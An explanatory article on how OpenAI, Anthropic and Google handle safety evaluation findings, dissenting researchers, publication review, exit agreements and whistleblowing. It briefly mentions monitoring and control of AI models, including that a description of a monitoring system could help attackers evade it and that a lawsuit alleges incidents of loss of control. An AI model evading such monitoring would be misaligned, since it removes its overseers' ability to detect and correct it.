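# How AI companies handle dissenting safety researchers and the publication of safety evaluation results

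## Who decides what happens to a safety finding in an AI company

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ researchers to run safety evaluations, which test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks, whether it tends to behave dangerously, or whether its safeguards work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have each published a safety framework, a set of company rules for handling severe risks. The rules include capability thresholds at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The companies usually publish a system card for a new model, which reports the model's evaluations and safeguards.

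AI companies sell the same models they evaluate for safety. Their executives decide what a worrying result means, whether it delays a release, and how much of it to publish. Some researchers object, and at Google and OpenAI such objections have grown into public disputes. Dissent here means a researcher's stated disagreement with a company's finding or decision about safety, whether or not anyone broke a rule. What a dissenter can achieve depends a good deal on who is making the decision at the time.

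### The path of a finding

A hypothetical company copies its rules from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). (OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).) Before testing an unreleased model on 40 simulated corporate networks, the company decides that breaking into 25 of them would suggest danger. A team of four runs the test, and the model breaks into 31 without human help.

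OpenAI has two danger levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. A score of 31 out of 40 does not show which level applies. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High, and at Critical it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

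The testing team influences the finding first, because the score depends on how the testers set up the model. OpenAI tells its testers to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. A weaker set-up would produce a lower score, and a reader who saw only the score could not tell why it was lower. The manager above the team has wide powers. The duties in OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness included running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

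The results then go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as expert attacks on the model or tests by an outside organisation. It makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", so the score informs the decision but does not determine it. Members might argue that the 40 simulated networks were easier than real ones, which is a fair scientific point and also the easiest way to weaken a finding. A request for deeper study can delay the finding. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

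Doubt can also lead a company to treat a finding as more serious. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A case similar to the invented one happened in August 2026. Astra, an upcoming model, performed well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI described the assessment as preliminary, published it before Astra's release, paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned tests by government agencies and independent organisations.

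When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rates a model High, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause harm, how well the protections work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or call the safeguards insufficient, but the CEO or the CEO's designate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Either can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must say publicly that it has done so, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival.

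Only the board of directors can overrule the CEO. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the evaluations for major releases, so unless the directors ask for more, they hear about the 31 networks from the people whose decision they would be reversing.

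The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the capability results and the reasoning behind its decision. It reserves the right to summarise or redact (remove passages), and the framework does not name who makes the cuts. Employees may request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. If the team wants to publish its method as a research paper, it may also have to go through publication review, a company check before staff can release a paper or report.

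The framework's promise to publish applies to releases, so if the 31 networks lead the CEO to shelve the model, the framework does not require the company to tell the public why. Staff may be using the model in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour.

Executives hold a similar position at Anthropic. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the overall risk from the company's models, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on development and release. They then send the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who have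 a say in who sits on the board. A written objection should therefore reach the directors even when the CEO rejects it. OpenAI's framework does not promise this. However, the directors receive the objection after the decision, and Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve a report beforehand only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

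### Four kinds of objection

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act on it, inside or outside the company. In ordinary speech the word stretches to cover nearly any employee who objects. Suppose one analyst on the invented team thinks the model belongs at Critical. She could do four different things:

- Technical disagreement: she tells the advisory group that it has misread the test. Nobody has broken a rule.
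- A report that someone broke a rule: she tells the compliance office that a manager deleted failed tests from the Safeguards Report.
- Disclosure to an authority: she sends the test records to a state attorney general.
- Publication: she posts the score online, or submits a paper about it to a conference.

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law or a company policy forbids retaliation. Retaliation is harmful treatment of a person for raising a concern, ranging from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. Most policies also require good faith, meaning a reasonable belief that the concern could be true. An analyst may easily meet that condition and still have no protection, because the rule's drafters had a different kind of objection in mind.

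Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation when they report possible noncompliance with its policy. It makes no such promise for feedback on draft Risk Reports, which it collects through a separate procedure. An analyst who thinks the CEO weighed the evidence badly has no noncompliance to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to the CEO. OpenAI invites a wider range of concerns, covering violations of its framework "or about its implementation", but it is unclear whether a dispute over one test score counts as implementation. Both companies have fuller written procedures for raising concerns, but a decision can still be bad without breaking the rules.

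The law has a similar gap, because a statute that protects reports of illegal conduct may not help someone who reports a danger that no law forbids. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, made this point in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. He thought that protection for public health concerns might cover some catastrophic risks, but was less sure about more unusual ones, such as a model's power to persuade. California had by then passed a law that protects some reports by AI staff, but the right to report something to an authority in confidence does not normally include a right to publish it.

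Most people who take a concern outside their organisation seem to have raised it internally first. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2021 report on its whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter within their organisations. The figure covers only people whose reports succeeded, in finance rather than AI, so it is only a rough guide. It does suggest that how a company treats an internal objection strongly affects whether the person later takes it outside.

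### The default position of a US employee

Employment is at will by default in nearly every US state. An employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract rules out that reason. The analyst therefore has no general right to keep her job while the company considers her argument, and she is protected only if an exception covers what she did.

The analyst will usually also have signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids her to reveal company information such as unpublished test results and normally still binds her after she leaves. Some companies add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. Being freed from one of these restrictions does not free her from the other. Anthropic, for example, promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that discourages people from raising safety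 concerns in public. That promise would let the analyst say she thinks a release was reckless, but it would not by itself let her publish the test records.

Trade secret law applies on top of any contract. It protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can sue over a leak, and serious cases can be crimes. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability for telling a government official or a lawyer in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The analyst faces the same difficulty as before, because she suspects a misjudgement rather than a violation of law.

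Pay may also discourage dissent. AI companies pay staff partly in shares or rights to shares, which employees typically earn over several years. An employee who loses her job loses any she has not yet earned, and while the company remains private she may need its cooperation to sell the rest. This applies even to OpenAI's head of preparedness, who decides when a model needs limits. SiliconANGLE reported that the post carried a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. Transformer lists at-will employment and the loss of future payouts among the reasons OpenAI's staff may not feel safe enough to speak out.

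These pressures can work even if a company dismisses no one. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the reporting procedure. AIWI campaigns on this subject and gives selected quotations rather than a count, so the quotations show that some insiders have this fear but not how common it is.

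### Reasons for secrecy, and the reason against

The company has legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the analyst's result. A log of 31 successful break-ins could serve as instructions for attackers, and a description of the monitoring system would help them avoid it. The report may also include training methods that a competitor would like to copy, or the names and messages of real people. Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redacting a Risk Report, and leaves the list open. It also reserves the right, in uncommon cases, to withhold information from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger its legal claim to confidentiality. Executives also worry that staff could release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing, a concern Transformer considers justified.

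One objection to all this is that outsiders cannot check a finding they never see. Anthropic acknowledges this when it defines a "significantly redacted" report as one whose public version leaves readers unable to assess whether they agree with the conclusions. It requires outside review of such a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the policy, calls that a very high bar.

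The grounds for secrecy mostly justify withholding details. The invented company could withhold the attack logs and still publish that the model broke into 31 of 40 networks, that the warning level was 25, and that one analyst disputed the rating. Hiding the score itself would need a different justification. Companies have motives to hide a bad score that aren't listed as grounds for redaction, because it can delay a product or become evidence in a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

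One way to ease the conflict is to use embedded evaluators, who come from another organisation but work inside the AI company, with access close to that of staff, to assess its safety practices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announced pilot projects with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and considers the access well short of what employees have. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce may not share results about internal-only models with the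 public.

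## Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru and company control of research papers

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In November 2020 a Google vice president ordered Gebru to withdraw a research paper about the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She left the company within two weeks. Google says she resigned, and Gebru says she was fired.

The participants' own emails cover much of the dispute. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains the full text of a message Gebru sent to colleagues and the message in which Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, explained her departure to staff. It does not include the email in which she set her conditions for staying, and the accounts of that email come from Dean and journalists.

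### From approval to withdrawal

Gebru wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Mitchell, three other members of the Google team, a graduate student, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats words without knowing what they mean. The paper is a review, with no experiments of its own. It covers earlier studies of the energy needed to train such models, and of biases in collections of text too large for anyone to check. One of the models it discusses is BERT, which Google had built into its search engine.

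In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a Wired investigation, Simonite (2021) found that senior people knew about the paper early. Gebru told Dean about the draft in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an executive on an internal review panel.

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it a day later, according to Vice. The authors sent it to an academic conference. In his email, Dean does not dispute that the paper was approved, but he complains that the approval came before the reviewers had given their feedback.

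On the afternoon of 19 November, a video meeting with Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google's research division, appeared in Gebru's calendar. At the meeting, later that day, Kacholia ordered her to withdraw the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls that Kacholia said product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

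Kacholia gave a document listing the paper's supposed flaws to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to her but not to send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the document proposed no specific edits. The people who wrote it, whose names she did not know, thought the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak. They also claimed that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

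Gebru replied the next day with six pages of answers and asked how she could revise the paper. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had expected a request for softer wording, because public relations and policy staff had watered down her team's results before. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the Google authors' names.

Dean told staff that the authors "were given feedback" on why the paper fell short. This is compatible with Gebru's account that Bengio read the criticisms aloud, but an author can do little with objections that she cannot reread or discuss with the people who made them. Google later told Simonite that managers weren't more open for fear that Gebru would spread the feedback around the company.

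### Resignation or dismissal

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team could cope. In the other, sent to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's best-known AI laboratory, she described the order to retract the paper and told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody at Google was accountable for the results.

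Kacholia refused the conditions the following day. She wrote that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects" and that parts of the mailing-list message were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru had already lost access to her corporate account.

Dean told staff a day later that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, had threatened to leave if she did not get them, and had therefore resigned. Gebru tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) similarly described a plan to resign after a transition period. Both sides therefore agree that she made staying conditional and proposed to leave later if Google refused. They disagree about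 whether Google accepted that proposal by ending her job at once.

Gebru's claim that Google fired her seems more accurate than Google's claim that she resigned. Google chose the date she left, and Kacholia gave misconduct as a reason for choosing it, which an employer who is only accepting a resignation does not need to do. Vice also reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats a worker as fired if she gives a leaving date and the employer removes her sooner. That rule does not fit her case perfectly, because she had offered to negotiate a date but had not named one. Under at-will employment, Google did not generally need her resignation to end her job.

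### Dean's defence of the decision

Dean first argued that the authors had allowed one day for a review that Google requires two weeks to complete. A staff group, Google Walkout for Real Change, responded with data from the company's internal reviews. Most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it, according to Vice's account of the group's letter. If the figures are right, Google routinely tolerated the lateness that Dean held against this paper. The group was campaigning for Gebru, so its figures deserve some caution, but Google did not immediately respond when Vice asked for comment. Lateness is also a weak reason for refusing to discuss changes, because by November the reviewers had read the paper.

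He also objected on scientific grounds, saying that the authors had ignored newer research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. In February 2021 he told a staff meeting that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better figures existed, according to a recording described in BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report. A reviewer should raise an error of that size. Gebru defended the citation. She also said that the paper had 128 references and that she had sought comments from people who build language models and people likely to disagree with her.

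The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. Dean may still have been right about the energy figures, but authors usually fix missing citations by revising, which Gebru had offered to do. Other researchers at Google told Simonite that managers often objected to AI papers and that authors could usually resolve the objections.

Dean wrote that he and Kacholia made the final decision. It is still unclear who pressed them to make it. One employee who had experience with the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected rival teams inside Google that also worked on responsible AI and had closer ties to product groups.

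### Three purposes of publication review

Companies review papers for different purposes, and some purposes should concern outsiders more than others. Hazard review removes details that would help someone cause harm, such as a working method for breaking into a network. Trade-secret review removes methods or data that a competitor could copy. Reputation review softens or stops papers that make the company or its products look bad.

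Reviewers at a company may object to a paper because it reveals dangerous details or trade secrets, or because it makes the company look bad. One way to tell these objections apart is to ask whether the reviewers would still object if the same details came with a flattering result. They would still have reason to withhold attack instructions or a secret training method, but an objection based on reputation would no longer apply.

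"Stochastic Parrots" contained little that an attacker or a competitor could use, because it reviewed work that other people had already published. Dean's stated concern was the paper's quality, which is a legitimate subject for review and falls outside all three categories. But the criticisms that Bengio read out, that the paper was too bleak and that Google's own systems avoided the problems, look at least partly like reputation review. Concerns about quality and reputation are hard to separate here, since a paragraph on Google's precautions could have made the paper more balanced and Google look better.

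### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. The report, published in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), is based on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with researchers. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020. Google's standard review already checked papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

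Researchers had to consult legal, policy, and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis, categories of race or political affiliation, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, and bias in Google's own services. The reason, according to one of the webpages, was that projects that seemed harmless were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

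Reuters also described changes to three papers:

- A senior manager told the authors of a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what users see on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the final version the authors wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they had removed all references to Google products.
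- After a request from company reviewers, the authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate, according to one source.
- The authors of a paper on extracting training data from language models removed passages about possible breaches of copyright and European privacy law.

The third paper comes closest to a safety evaluation, because the researchers tested whether models would reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers before the paper was published. In February 2021 one of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues about "deeply insidious" edits by Google's lawyers. He said the lawyers required the researchers to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and to delete references to Google technology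 and the finding that models had leaked copyrighted content.

Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said that it had no problem with the topic, and that the paper was edited thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. That could explain the removal of a word like "breach", but not why "concerns" had to become "considerations", since neither is a legal term, or why the authors had to leave out Google's technology. Some of the edits may have served a separate interest by reducing Google's legal exposure, but word changes like these are good evidence that the review was also meant to protect its reputation. Readers of the finished paper would have had no way of knowing about the changes.

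Mitchell told Reuters that blocking research on grounds unrelated to good peer review was a serious censorship problem. Google declined to comment on that story, but Dean said separately that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process. He said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year. That total shows that Google let a great deal of work through, but not how much of it was critical of Google.

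### Mitchell's dismissal and the promised changes

Mitchell believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's treatment. According to sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her corporate email account for notes she had kept about discrimination. Google locked her account in January 2021 and said she had downloaded many files and shared them with people outside the company. It dismissed her on 19 February.

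In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said it fired Mitchell for several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* reported that Google said investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's dismissal.

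These accounts are compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule in order to document mistreatment. Whether Google retaliated against her depends on whether it would have dismissed someone else for copying the same files, and neither side's statement settles that. Employees who suspect retaliation also face a practical difficulty, because much of the evidence is likely to be in the employer's own systems, and copying it may be a ground for dismissal.

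On the same day, Google told staff that it had finished its inquiry into Gebru's departure. It declined to say what the inquiry had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean apologised for not handling the matter "with more sensitivity". Google promised to streamline its process for publishing research, link vice presidents' pay partly to diversity goals, and hire more staff to work on retention. It also planned to have human resources review sensitive departures, KTVZ reported. Gebru replied on Twitter that Google was now saying it should probably do some of what she had asked for, but was holding no one accountable, according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021).

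At the February staff meeting, Dean conceded that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google was already testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk. Executives promised to introduce it by the end of June and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

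The reported changes could make the process easier to follow, but none would let authors learn who had reviewed their paper or appeal a refusal. A Google source later told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. In April 2021, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how, and that companies set up whistleblowing procedures inside their laboratories. Gebru called for legal protection for industry researchers and thought conferences might adopt a rule against censorship.

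The dispute hurt Google. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, Bengio left for Apple, and the conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Mitchell had earlier told executives that publishing the paper would support the argument that Google could police itself. The paper was published anyway, without Google's name on it. Mitchell's attorney said Google had ordered her to remove her name, and an online version listed "Shmargaret Shmitchell" as an author.

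### Publication rules at Google DeepMind in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, by then Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to the extract in techxpgaming's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). DeepMind now delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers today. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 for anyone to use.

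The six-month embargo is a trade-secret review. A company that pays for a discovery understandably wants to use it before its competitors do, and the delay is at least temporary, like the delays that publication clauses in drug research commonly allow a sponsor. DeepMind's reply addressed this part of the criticism. According to a summary by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, the company said that under the changes researchers learned early on what they could publish and so wasted less effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

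Other parts of the report point to reputation review. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was especially reluctant to release papers that made Gemini, Google's AI model, look worse than its rivals. A weak score would rarely help a competitor build anything. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, DeepMind also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. That is harder to classify, because the delay might have been hazard review if attackers could exploit the weakness, or DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a quarrel.

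The evidence here is weaker than in Gebru's case because it comes from unnamed researchers who spoke to a newspaper, and there are no drafts to compare with final versions. Strict review may also make it harder to keep researchers. Fortune (2026) reported data from Zeki showing that, of the researchers and senior engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter joined Anthropic, 21 percent joined Meta and 14 percent joined OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought the tighter rules might have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. The departures coincided with the rules, but pay and competition for staff could also explain many of the moves. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's questions.

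### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI faced a similar accusation later in 2025, over research on how AI affects the economy. Wired, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing work on harmful effects such as job losses. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One, Tom Cunningham, quit in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Sources told Wired that his farewell message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. He declined to comment publicly and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, Gizmodo reported.

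OpenAI rejected the criticism and said its economists still published rigorous analysis, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. It also pointed out it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's research, as Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* notes. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal memo after Cunningham's departure that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems and, as a leader in the field, take responsibility for outcomes.

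Kwon's argument is reasonable as a view of how a company should spend its time, but it is a poor reason to withhold a finished study, because readers can use an estimate of job losses whether or not the company that produced it has a remedy. Such an estimate is not dangerous in the way attack instructions are. It might reveal confidential customer data, but OpenAI could remove the data and keep the conclusion. So if the former staff are right, OpenAI was reviewing research to protect its reputation.

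That remains an allegation. The press accounts do not identify a study that OpenAI blocked, so there is no draft to check, as there was for the recommendation paper at Google. Such a draft may never have existed, because a company that steers its researchers towards some questions and away from others does not need to reject their papers. Google's rule that staff consult lawyers and public relations teams before starting on a sensitive topic could have had the same effect.

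## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

A researcher who cannot publish a criticism while working at a company can resign and then publish it. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused.

### How the exit agreements worked

Employees usually think of vested equity, the shares they have earned, as pay they already have, and many at OpenAI expected most of their pay to come from equity.

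Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published on the news site Vox, made the terms public. Five days later, Vox published company documents showing that OpenAI had sent a departing employee a letter telling her to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue the company, within 60 days if she wanted to keep her vested equity. The release came with a nondisclosure clause and a non-disparagement clause that lasted for life. She could lose all her vested equity if she refused to sign or later broke the terms.

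Companies that want departing employees to stay silent usually pay them, for example with severance. In return for silence, OpenAI offered employees only the vested equity they already had.

In practice, a departing employee could have much less than 60 days to sign. Vox found two cases in which the offer expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another wanted two more weeks, and OpenAI told them that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

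One former employee declined to sign the exit agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped warning that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their shares. Without access to them, he could have kept his equity but might have been unable to sell it for years.

OpenAI's power to do this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles its equity. They allowed OpenAI to decide who could take part in tender offers, and to cut a person's vested equity to zero if it dismissed them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

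The agreement's nondisclosure clause covered its own existence, so a former employee broke the agreement by admitting to having signed it. Contracts often have confidential terms, but this secrecy also prevented outsiders from knowing whether a former safety researcher had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them. Job applicants had little chance of learning what they would face on leaving.

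Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times article in the NZ Herald. Piper reported at first that he had surrendered the money. OpenAI later said it had cancelled nobody's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so he seems not to have lost it, though he could not have known that when he refused. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, although he said he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

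### OpenAI's response

OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a policy change. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman, the CEO, apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier. Kwon took responsibility for the delay.

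Vox then found Altman's signature on the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, and Kwon's on a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. A CEO may sign long legal documents without reading every clause, so the signature does not prove that Altman's account was false. But when Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, the company did not directly answer. Kwon's position is harder to defend because the letter he signed was short.

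OpenAI is not known to have taken back anyone's vested equity. This is a weak defence of the policy, because most former employees gave in and signed, so the company had no need to carry out its threat.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement clauses or clauses against recruiting its staff, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, because OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. By the end of July OpenAI was telling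 senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former staff.

OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This was only a prediction, and Vox urged OpenAI to promise not to exclude critics from the offers.

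### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, the month Kokotajlo resigned, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says a security warning he sent to the board was a major reason.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He shared the memo with the board. According to his account in NDTV, he learned days later that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because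 directors had pressed them about security.

The human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said the department called his concern about theft by the Chinese Communist Party "racist" and "unconstructive", and the company questioned him about his loyalty. Futurism reported his claim that OpenAI searched his computer before dismissing him.

The alleged leak was a different document, which Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 and sent to three outside researchers for feedback. In it he set out his ideas about the safety and security measures that would be needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a person can. OpenAI considered the document sensitive, but he denies that it was. The disputed passage was a projection that AGI would arrive by 2027 or 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Former OpenAI employee alleges plan for AGI bidding war*.

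Most of the published detail comes from Aschenbrenner, including what OpenAI told him, so it is hard to know how the company weighed the two documents. He agrees that he sent one outside the company, which an employer can treat as a breach of confidentiality even if the contents seem harmless. But if his account of the dates and the search is accurate, the memo probably also contributed to his dismissal, because the company found the other document, from the previous year, only after he had annoyed its leaders.

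Most reporting policies would also treat the two documents differently. They usually protect a memo to the board, because directors have the power to act on a security problem. They do not normally protect a document shared with three researchers who have no authority over OpenAI. An employer that wants to punish someone for a protected report can look for an unprotected one to give as the reason.

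### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. They also said that whistleblower protections did not cover dangers that no law forbids.

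They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
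4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first.

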